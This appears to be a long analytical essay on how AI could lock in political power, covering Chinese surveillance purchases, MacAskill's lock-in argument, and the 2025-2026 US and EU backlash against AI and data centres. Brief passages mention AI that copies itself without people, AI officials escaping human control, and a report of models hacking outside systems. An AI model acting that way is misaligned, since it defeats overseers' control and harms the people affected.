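| Almost impossible to reverse | Steady improvement in training methods; new methods that need far less computing; the training of a catastrophically dangerous model; the release of one; the release of AI that can run and copy itself without people |
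| Difficult to reverse | AI chips spread too widely to track; chip factories spread too; training across many small sites; limits on research fail; society depends on AI and the public supports it; power shifts among states |
| Reversible | AI companies gain influence; cheats defeat the monitoring of chips; states refuse inspections; nobody enforces the rules |

The ratings are one researcher's judgements. All five developments in the top row are technical. Nobody can make everyone forget a better training method or prove that no copy of a model remains. These developments are locked in without self-reinforcement, because they are very hard to reverse from the first day.

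Better training methods also make restraint harder each year. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips to train today. A run of the same length would need about 120 chips in four years at the slow rate, or fewer than three chips in two years at the fast rate. Inspectors who could once have watched a few giant data centres would have to look into ordinary offices and universities. A government that waits therefore has to impose a much more intrusive rule, which gives more people a reason to fight it.

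### Who would defend it?

AI companies have much to lose from restraint and a growing amount of money to resist it. Their profits pay for lobbying, and lighter rules raise profits, creating a power-based loop. Barnett expects the companies to use their own AI for persuasion as well, and mentions that one apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit critics. Still, Barnett considers company influence reversible, and the companies also compete with one another.

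AI companies may have allies in defending themselves. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, imagines an "AI-loyalist" bloc that would include workers at AI firms, the businesses that serve them and the firms that build their infrastructure, all of whom would depend on further growth. In Hellman's study of post-communist countries, the early winners who stalled reform were powerful because they were few and rich. AI's early winners could also have numbers, with a few rich owners to organise the bloc and many employees to vote for it. Jedlička expects people who have lost work or independence to form an opposing bloc, unless governments share the gains or protect their roles.

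The evidence for a legitimation loop is thinner. Such a loop would require people to think it proper for AI to have authority, and to pass that belief on. Kulveit and colleagues describe a small example, though, of a pattern that spread through reports of itself. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on an emotional, occasionally hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text became training material for later models. Models from other companies then took on the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

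Jedlička thinks political choices can leave similar traces, or "foundational imprints", in models and their successors. Some Chinese models, for example, refuse politically sensitive questions in ways that fit Chinese regulations. A child who learned history from such a model might take the gaps for granted, much as the American judges in Orren's study learned from old rulings what was proper between master and servant. But these loops look fairly easy to break. Developers now usually adjust their products to keep Sydney out, and a government can remove a rule it has imposed. The United States, the European Union and China regulate AI differently, so a belief that took hold in one need not take hold in the others.

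### What Chinese police bought after unrest

The best evidence that such a loop has operated concerns facial recognition in China, and it is now several years old. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) collected 9,267 reported episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, including protests, demands and threats. They also searched almost three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found about 28,000 in which police and other security agencies had bought from facial-recognition firms.

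After unrest in a prefecture, an area usually centred on one city, local security agencies bought more facial recognition in the next quarter. A one-standard-deviation rise in unrest, roughly 18 more episodes in a quarter, was associated with a 0.2-standard-deviation rise in purchases, or about 0.7 more contracts compared with an average of 1.7.

Security agencies might have been buying more in those places anyway, so the economists also used local weather to estimate the effect of unrest. When there was unrest elsewhere in China, conditions such as thunder and poor visibility helped predict whether it would occur locally too. Unrest linked to the weather also led to more purchases, and the estimated effect was nearly twice as large.

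It was harder to tell whether the technology worked, because the agencies bought it where unrest was common. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how much weather that favours unrest increased it in places that had previously bought different amounts of AI. One standard deviation more AI cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter, though the margin of error runs from almost nothing to almost half. The cut was at least half where the agencies had also bought high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone had no detectable effect, and neither did AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools. These null results make it less likely that the AI only reflected an efficient local government.

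The suppliers gained too. In the two years after its first contract from a security agency in a place with recent unrest, a firm released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half, and some were for commercial customers. The firm also became about three times as likely to start exporting.

Beraja and colleagues conclude that autocracy and AI innovation reinforce each other. Half of this loop may slow itself down, because the agencies bought AI in response to unrest, and AI that reduces unrest also removes a reason to buy more. The extra purchases did fade after the first quarter. But the firms' skill can keep growing, because they also sell to shops and foreign governments. Beraja and colleagues don't think China owes its stability mainly to AI, and they say other features of autocracy, such as the risk that the state will seize a successful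 business, could offset the loop.

Later work gives reasons to doubt that every autocracy could do the same. In Gomes's (2026) mathematical model, deep autocracy and fast AI progress go together only if surveillance works very well. If it works badly, deeper autocracy comes with declining technology, output and welfare. In Africa, the Institute of Development Studies and its partner found little independent evidence that surveillance cameras reduce crime, but clearer evidence that they appear around opposition activity and protest routes, according to African Arguments' *AI and the New Machinery of African Repression*. The cameras' placement is good evidence of what governments want them for, but not of whether they serve that purpose.

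*The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, by Anastasopoulos and Lian, describes a problem that better cameras won't remove. Any system that predicts who will cause trouble needs a threshold for calling a person risky, and a lower threshold catches more real opponents but also more innocent people. Suppose a system watches a million adults, 100 of whom are organising a protest movement. If it catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everybody else, the police get a list of about 10,100 names. More than 99 per cent of the people on it are not organisers, and arresting them all would probably lead more people to join the movement. This limit is weaker than it used to be, though, because AI can also review the 10,100 files one by one, which no secret police force could do quickly with human officers.

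*AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) questions the assumption that AI helps autocracies more than democracies. The Chinese study can't settle that, since it covers one country, one technology and a period before chatbots. It does show that a government can respond to a protest in a way that lastingly improves its ability to deal with future ones.

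### Rulers who need fewer people

Beraja and colleagues also found that police departments hired fewer officers a year after buying the AI, and that a larger share of the recruits worked at desks. A ruler who needs fewer police officers relies on fewer people who could refuse an order.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve their people partly because they need them as taxpayers, workers, officials and soldiers. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to pay less attention to them. If AI came to produce most of a country's output, its government could live on taxes from AI companies in much the same way. Soldiers and police also restrain a government, because any of them may refuse an order and because it can't do too much harm to the part of the population they come from.

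In Venezuela in 1958, a general strike and a revolt in the armed forces drove out Pérez Jiménez. Both worked because his regime needed the people who turned against it. If machines had run the oil industry and guarded the palace, the strike would have harmed his regime much less, and there would have been fewer officers to revolt.

A reactive sequence would end if the losers could no longer make countermoves. In the terms of Friedman's urn, *b* would fall to zero and the lead would stop shrinking. Rising benefits can't do this by themselves. Employers and workers who like an arrangement make countermoves less likely to succeed, but the losers can still make them and sometimes win. If the losers could do nothing, the arrangement would not need to become more useful or popular, and most people could go on hating it.

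In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines that one dominant power develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with general abilities at least equal to a person's. The power trains the AGI to understand and enforce a constitution, gives it control of automated police and armies, and stores copies of it in several places. If anybody doubts that the working version still interprets the constitution as its founders meant, they can load a copy of the original and ask it.

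MacAskill takes the argument from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. The paper defines lock-in as a large drop in uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run. This is broader than being hard to reverse, because it includes features that don't exist yet. If events this year made it nearly certain that one country would dominate the world in 2100, its dominance would already be locked in by this definition.

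Leaders who can very probably hold power for ten years might use that time to secure the next twenty, and the twenty to secure the next forty, so a regime may not need centuries of security at the start. MacAskill calls this lock-in escape velocity. How long the regime would last depends on the risk of losing power in each of these longer and longer terms. The table gives a regime's chance of survival under three assumptions. In the last column, the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves with each new term.

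| Years since the start | 10% risk every ten years | 10% risk in each term, with terms that double in length | Terms double and the risk halves each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 70 | 48% | 73% | 83% |
| 310 | 4% | 59% | 82% |
| 1,270 | Almost zero | 48% | 81% |

An ordinary regime looks more like the first column, where the risk is the same in every doubling term. Such a regime has roughly even odds of lasting a thousand years, but it is certain to fall eventually. Only a regime whose risk keeps falling quickly has a real chance of never losing power, about 81 per cent on these numbers.

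There is no strong reason to expect the risk to fall so reliably. Each term would bring new technologies, foreign rivals and quarrels over succession. MacAskill replies that a single world power would have no rivals, that leaders might live indefinitely, and that the supply of disruptive inventions will one day run out. These are large assumptions, and MacAskill is not confident they will hold.

A more immediate condition is that AI systems obey the ruler. Kulveit and colleagues say that AI officials would not build their own power bases or defy their superiors, but only if people succeed in controlling them. A ruler who replaces officers with AI also comes to depend on whoever builds, repairs and updates it. A few hundred engineers are much easier to watch than a hundred thousand soldiers, but each engineer could do far more damage.

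Jedlička's main objection concerns the period when people can still resist. In the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, every feedback makes things worse and people hardly resist, which Jedlička finds implausible after two centuries of machine-breaking, strikes and labour movements. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that people may notice too late, because economic losses weaken them politically and political losses make the economic ones harder to reverse. Rulers would need people less only gradually, and meanwhile people could still strike, vote and rebel. Both sides could accept that the outcome depends on whether people resist effectively before they lose the ability to.

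### How fast is AI really spreading?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, think there will be plenty of time because they expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity and the internet did. They distinguish three stages, which a review in the legal journal Jotwell illustrates. Creating a new language model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and getting many law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion.

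Technology takes time to spread because organisations have to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Paul David's finding that factories took about forty years to get much benefit from electricity, because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and the jobs. For AI, they cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, although it assisted with at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. People have come to use AI much more in the more than two years since that survey.

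If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that societies will adopt AI slowly, the political changes it drives will gradually become harder to reverse, and courts, unions and regulators will have time to adapt. The two want governments to concentrate on resilience, meaning the ability to absorb harm and recover from it, rather than on keeping powerful models out of people's hands. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they found it strange that interest in their essay surged after GPT-5, OpenAI's model of August 2025, disappointed some users. They don't think the quality of one product should change anyone's mind about their argument, which concerns how societies absorb a technology.

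*ai is not normal technology*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, attributes much of the essay's popularity to people, including the post's writer, wanting it to be true. That may be so, but it doesn't affect whether the essay is right. A stronger reply, made by the writer Scott Alexander in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, is that people don't wait for their institutions. A doctor or a lawyer can consult a chatbot at work without any new building, budget or committee. Hila's officials could likewise stop checking their briefs years before the ministry had any policy on AI, and an outsider who looked only at the ministry's official procedures would think that nothing had changed.

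The Chinese security agencies also moved faster than the comparison with electricity suggests, buying facial recognition within a quarter of the unrest. But buying a system doesn't guarantee using it well. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for the World Bank, Narayanan stresses the gap between what a model can do and what a product built on it does for its users. The African cameras may be an example of this gap.

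Slow diffusion of AI would not rule out lock-in, because the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe is also gradual. They disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor less about speed than about whether institutions will correct course along the way. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in charge of those institutions, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect each step to weaken the people who would have to make the corrections.

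An average speed also hides large differences between institutions. Hospitals and courts answer to patients, judges and insurers, and may take decades to reorganise around AI. A police force answers mainly to the government, so a determined ruler might reorganise it in only a few years. If that happened, the ruler's opponents could lose their ability to respond long before most people depended on AI for anything important.

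## What countermoves has AI already set off?

Americans who object to AI can still vote, sue, sign petitions and lobby, and they have done all four since 2025. AI companies and the federal government have responded. These events are so close together that one can appear to have caused the next just because it came first. The evidence that one step caused another is strongest when the people who took the later step said what they were responding to, or when the text of an order identifies its target.

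### The first state laws

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied 2019 to 2022, when neither party had a settled position on AI. In December 2021 they emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices (about 2 per cent) answered. They also followed AI laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado through the hearings and votes.

The legislators largely agreed about AI in general. About 65 per cent thought it better to start regulating at once than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. About three-quarters of Democrats and 70 per cent of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. They disagreed on more specific questions. For example, 51 per cent of Democrats thought the risks of police use outweighed the benefits, compared with 18 per cent of Republicans.

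Jacobson and colleagues name four triggers that can turn a new issue into a party issue:

- How lawmakers define the problem. In 2019 an Idaho bill required proof that software for assessing defendants before trial was free of bias. Opponents denied that racial bias was a problem. The Republican sponsor dropped the requirement and kept one that let the public inspect the software, and the bill passed unanimously.
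- Which policy tool they choose. In 2019 both parties in Illinois supported a law that made employers get applicants' consent before AI assessed their video interviews. Two years later, an amendment required some employers to report applicants' race, and a small group of Republicans voted against it.
- Who takes part. When Colorado debated insurers' use of AI in 2021, the insurance industry testified against the bill, civil rights and consumer groups testified for it, and no academics appeared. The vote split along party lines.
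- Which policy area the bill falls in. A year later Colorado restricted facial recognition in schools as well as in policing, so the bill was about more than crime. Six academics supported it, and so did some Republicans.

Colorado's second law was less partisan than its first, so these cases don't show partisanship growing with every law. Illinois comes closest to that pattern, because its 2021 amendment built directly on its 2019 act. The study covers only bills that passed, so it can't show how many others failed because of partisanship.

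The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail, was one of the Idaho bill's strongest supporters. Software that helped judges release more people without bail threatened its members' business. Unlike the farm labourers of 1830, who had to break the machines that threatened them, the bail insurers helped to draft the law.

### Washington against the states

State lawmakers introduced nearly 150 AI bills between 2019 and 2022, Jacobson and colleagues report. They introduced more than 1,200 in 2025, according to McGuire in *The Coming AI Backlash*. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the measure in July by 99 votes to 1.

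President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order in December 2025 that threatened to withhold federal money from states with the most onerous AI laws (Lissner 2026, *A Populist Backlash Over AI is Brewing in America*). In March 2026 the White House published a policy framework that again focused on overriding state rules, though it supported federal measures to protect children.

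The order is, by its own account, a countermove against state laws that "threaten to stymie innovation". It is harder to show that the states then reacted to Washington. In April 2026 at least 11 states were considering a pause on building data centres, according to Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026*. But those proposals grew out of disputes over electricity and land, and would probably have happened without the order.

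### Twenty-one million dollars on one candidate

In June 2025 New York's legislature passed a bill by state assembly member Alex Bores that required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans. Two months later, AI executives and investors launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a group that may spend without limit on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) puts the group's starting fund at $140 million. OpenAI president Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz reportedly gave $50 million each.

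Super PACs like Leading the Future wanted to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who pushed them (Stan 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*). Their spending was a response to state laws, and it provoked further responses. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026) describes how a rival network, Public First, formed within months to counter Leading the Future. Public First supports tighter regulation, and its donors include Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Ordinary employees of AI companies set up a third group, the Guardrails Alliance, with the slogan "AI billionaires are buying our elections. We're fighting back."

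The two big networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Bores, who ran for Congress in New York City and lost in June. If his defeat counts as an effective countermove, the reaction delay was about a year. But New York's governor had signed an amended version of Bores's bill in December 2025, and his defeat didn't repeal it. Similarly, Iowa voters removed three judges in 2010, but same-sex marriage stayed legal. Defeating a bill's author can still frighten other legislators, which was part of the plan.

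After the primaries the AI networks became more cautious. Sledge found that by late October only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance observers told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI was. This may be right, but AI groups might have spent heavily on safe seats anyway, because they copied much of the crypto super PACs' method. The journalist Molly White has shown that these PACs prefer to back likely winners, which earns goodwill and makes their record look good.

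Candidates backed by crypto and AI groups lost nine of the twelve competitive races that had a result by the morning after the vote, according to *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Crypto groups supplied about $170 million of the two industries' $250 million, so the AI groups' share was about $80 million. They spent almost $4.1 million on Darline Graham, the losing Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina.

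Democrats won control of Congress, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping them. The results are weak evidence for this, because the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections and many of the losing candidates were Republicans who might have lost even without AI money. Some winners had AI money behind them too. In Colorado, Manny Rutinel unseated a Republican after groups that favour AI regulation spent more than $1.5 million to help him.

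### Forty towns vote on data centres

Local votes are better evidence, because people were voting directly on something AI companies wanted to build. Data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI, use a lot of electricity and land. They had already been an issue in November 2025, when Democrats won the governorships of Virginia and New Jersey and seats on the commission that regulates Georgia's utilities.

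Individual projects often provoke a political reaction directly. In Festus, Missouri, the council approved an agreement for a $6 billion data centre on 360 acres. Voters then removed all four council members who were up for re-election, according to Development Docket's *Data Centers Are Now a Midterm Election Issue* (2026). In Hilliard, Ohio, Amazon broke ground on a site stretching from a playground to an elementary school. The mother of a child at the school began collecting signatures at her book club for a statewide ban, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

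In April 2026 Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed at least five local votes on data centres in four states. By 3 November there were 41 in ten states, according to a CNBC report quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Adam Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures, and that 77 per cent of voters rejected data centres.

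These numbers overstate the effect a little. Adam Mahoney writes that voters banned construction or halted planned projects everywhere except Harwood, but some of the votes were advisory. In Joliet, Illinois, nearly 80 per cent voted against letting the city council approve data centres, but the council may still approve them. Many of the votes also took place only because local people already cared enough to start a measure, so the 77 per cent figure does not represent the country as a whole.

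It is also uncertain how much of this opposition concerns AI. The Brookings commentary treats data centres as a stand-in for wider worries about AI, especially about jobs. Betz (2026) reports in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* that voters mostly raised electricity bills and local control. Adam Mahoney traces the movement to older campaigns against pollution in Black neighbourhoods, including one in Memphis against a data centre built by Elon Musk's company xAI. Opposition of this kind might fade if companies paid for their own power and built further from schools, but fear of losing a job to AI would not.

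The most likely explanation is a conjuncture. Rising electricity bills and anger about polluting neighbours had their own histories, and they coincided with a building boom that AI had started.

### What have the polls asked?

Most polls on AI show that Americans are worried, but they measure different worries. Lissner collects several of these polls, and The McDowell News' *Data center politics* reports the Gallup survey on data centres.

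| Poll | What it asked American adults | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2025 | Whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both | 50% more concerned, 10% more excited |
| Pew, June 2025 | How high they rated AI's risks and benefits to society | 57% rated the risks high, 25% the benefits |
| Gallup, spring 2025 | Whether they trusted AI to make fair and unbiased decisions | 60% did not |
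| YouGov, reported February 2026 | Whether they worried that AI could eventually threaten humanity | 77% did |
| Gallup, early 2026 | Whether they favoured or opposed AI data centres in their area | About 71% opposed, barely a quarter in favour |

Pew has asked for several years whether people are more concerned than excited about AI. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 per cent in late 2022 to 52 per cent in the summer of 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, and then stayed at about half. General concern was therefore flat while the campaign against data centres grew. To organise, people needed something nearby that they could vote against, rather than greater worry about AI.

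How much AI appears to matter to voters depends heavily on how a poll asks about it. McGuire notes that AI did not appear in a Gallup poll on the country's most important issues. In that poll, people name a problem in their own words, and most name the economy, immigration or the government. Miller (2026), in *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda*, quotes a report that a poll published the day after the midterms found more than half of voters considered AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote. Polls that name a topic usually get much larger numbers, because people agree that it matters even if they wouldn't have thought of it themselves. Both results can be accurate, but neither shows how many people changed their vote.

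### From an employees' letter to an audit deadline

Some of the resistance came from inside the industry. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. They were responding to what their employers were building, not to any law or election.

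In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced systems. It has not become law. The bill came within two months of the letter, but by January Sanders had already proposed a halt to data centre construction, so he probably didn't need the letter to prompt him. The bill would also do much more than the employees asked for.

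On 29 September Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose title uses the administration's preferred name for AI. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as Washington's response to an alarming run of safety failures. That week's news included a report that OpenAI executives had dismissed warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

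The terms of the Accord fit Basu's account, since outside evaluators are a sensible response to companies that ignore warnings from their own staff. Trump instead presented it as proof that the industry could police itself. Calls for stricter laws had been growing all year, and a voluntary agreement gives politicians a reason not to pass them. The Accord was probably a response to both the failures and the calls for regulation. Amodei signed it and called it only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility.

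On 4 October, Trump announced a task force under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. It has 120 days to report, and its aims include preventing "overregulation", according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). On 3 December, the task force and the companies agreed on the Accord's first deadlines. Each company must form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

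Officials described the December deadlines as a way of carrying out the Accord, which had promised audits five weeks before the elections. The deadlines came a month after the elections, and the vote may have made the task force hurry, but the timing alone isn't enough to establish that. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the companies face no penalty for missing the deadlines.

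### Europe delays its own law

In the European Union, the most effective countermove so far has come from companies that wanted fewer rules. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, was due to impose requirements on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. In November the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone most of these requirements until December 2027.

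The companies were openly reacting to the act. The Commission gave a different reason, that the technical standards firms needed to comply were not ready. This was true, and would have been a problem even without the companies' letter. Some pressure also came from Washington, where the Trump administration had repeatedly attacked European technology rules. Nobody outside the Commission can say how much each of these factors mattered.

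The same agreement added a ban on AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent, after a scandal the previous winter in which users of Musk's chatbot Grok produced such images in large numbers. The amendment was thus a response to both the cost of regulation and harm done by AI.

European voters are hardly more relaxed about AI than Americans. In Britain, which is outside the EU, 45 per cent of adults see AI as a risk to society and 16 per cent see it as an opportunity, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Why the AI Techlash Is a Test of Leadership* (2026). A march against AI in London drew hundreds of people in February 2026, while the same organisers had drawn a few dozen a year earlier. But people in the EU who worry about AI can point to a law, which the EU has partly postponed but not repealed. People in the United States, which has no comparable national law,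 have blocked buildings instead.

### Will the backlash grow, and could it last?

Two fellows of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, predicted a backlash against AI before the midterms. Lissner, who worked on national security in the Biden administration, expected disputes over data centres to be an early sign of a broader movement, with jobs as the next dispute. The evidence included meetings with more than 300 Americans who had come to discuss foreign policy but wanted to talk about AI. Lissner is giving advice to Democrats, and thinks they can win on the issue if they offer regulation, help for displaced workers and controls on exports to China.

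McGuire goes further and predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election. The prediction rests on estimates that the abilities of leading models double about every four months, which would make them roughly 250 times greater by the election, after eight doublings. But voters respond to lost jobs, higher bills and accidents rather than to model abilities, and those effects depend on how quickly employers and governments adopt AI. McGuire wants the United States to keep its lead over China and fears that a government that puts off regulation will eventually pass a bad law in a crisis.

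Lissner's forecast has been fairly accurate so far. Data centres became a leading issue in the midterms, and resistance crossed party lines, as Lissner had predicted. Sanders, a socialist, and Ron DeSantis, the conservative governor of Florida, had both come out against them by January. But mass job losses, the main driver of resistance in both forecasts, had not decided an election by the end of 2026.

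The Brookings commentary mainly argues that AI should be under democratic control rather than left to a few executives, and it treats the 2026 elections as a referendum on that question. Voters in Joliet or Festus would probably have described their own choice more narrowly.

The Tony Blair Institute argues that governments should embrace AI, and that moratoriums on data centres are blunt measures whose effects could last longer than the anger behind them. It cites nuclear power, where the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, and the political reaction to them, contributed to decades of stagnation. The institute has an interest in the question, because one of its largest donors has been the foundation of Larry Ellison, whose company Oracle builds AI data centres.

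The nuclear comparison is better than it may look, though not quite for the reason the institute gives. Accidents can't explain the whole decline, because American utilities had begun cancelling reactors before Three Mile Island, largely because of cost and weak demand. But a 1976 California law stopped new nuclear plants until the country had a way to dispose of the waste, and it lasted for decades. Once the industry stopped building, it lost engineers and suppliers, which left fewer people and companies to campaign for repeal. A ban on data centres might become entrenched in the same way if builders moved elsewhere permanently.

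Dublin is a counterexample. Data centres used about a fifth of Ireland's electricity by 2023, and the grid operator had largely stopped connecting new ones around the capital, a pause it expected to last until 2028. In December 2025 the regulator replaced the pause with conditions, chiefly that new data centres provide their own generating capacity. The Tony Blair Institute cites the pause as a blunt measure, but it was temporary and led to a more precise rule. An engineering limit may be easier to relax than one imposed by a vote, because an official can say when the engineering limit no longer applies.

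### What have the reactions changed?

Opponents have slowed some data center construction. In the first three months of 2026 they blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion, about as many projects as in all of 2025, according to Data Center Watch figures cited by Brookings. The count combines permanent refusals with delays of a few months. Resistance on this scale has probably done more to move and delay construction than to reduce it, because a developer that one town turns away can apply to the next, and four companies alone invested roughly $400 billion in 2025.

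Local rules have changed most clearly, since some of the November votes were binding. State and national politicians have also begun to adjust. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, issued new directives on data centres after the polls turned. In January, Trump joined calls for technology companies to pay their fair share of electricity costs, but by August the opposition had grown enough that he defended the industry, as Levy (2026) reports in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*.

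Political debate over AI has changed much more than national policy has. By McGuire's account, AI policy was a "total nonfactor" in the 2024 presidential election. Two years later, the issue had rival super PACs and was on the ballot in ten states, and the president was publicly defending data centres. But the main new national commitments on safety were voluntary ones made by the companies.
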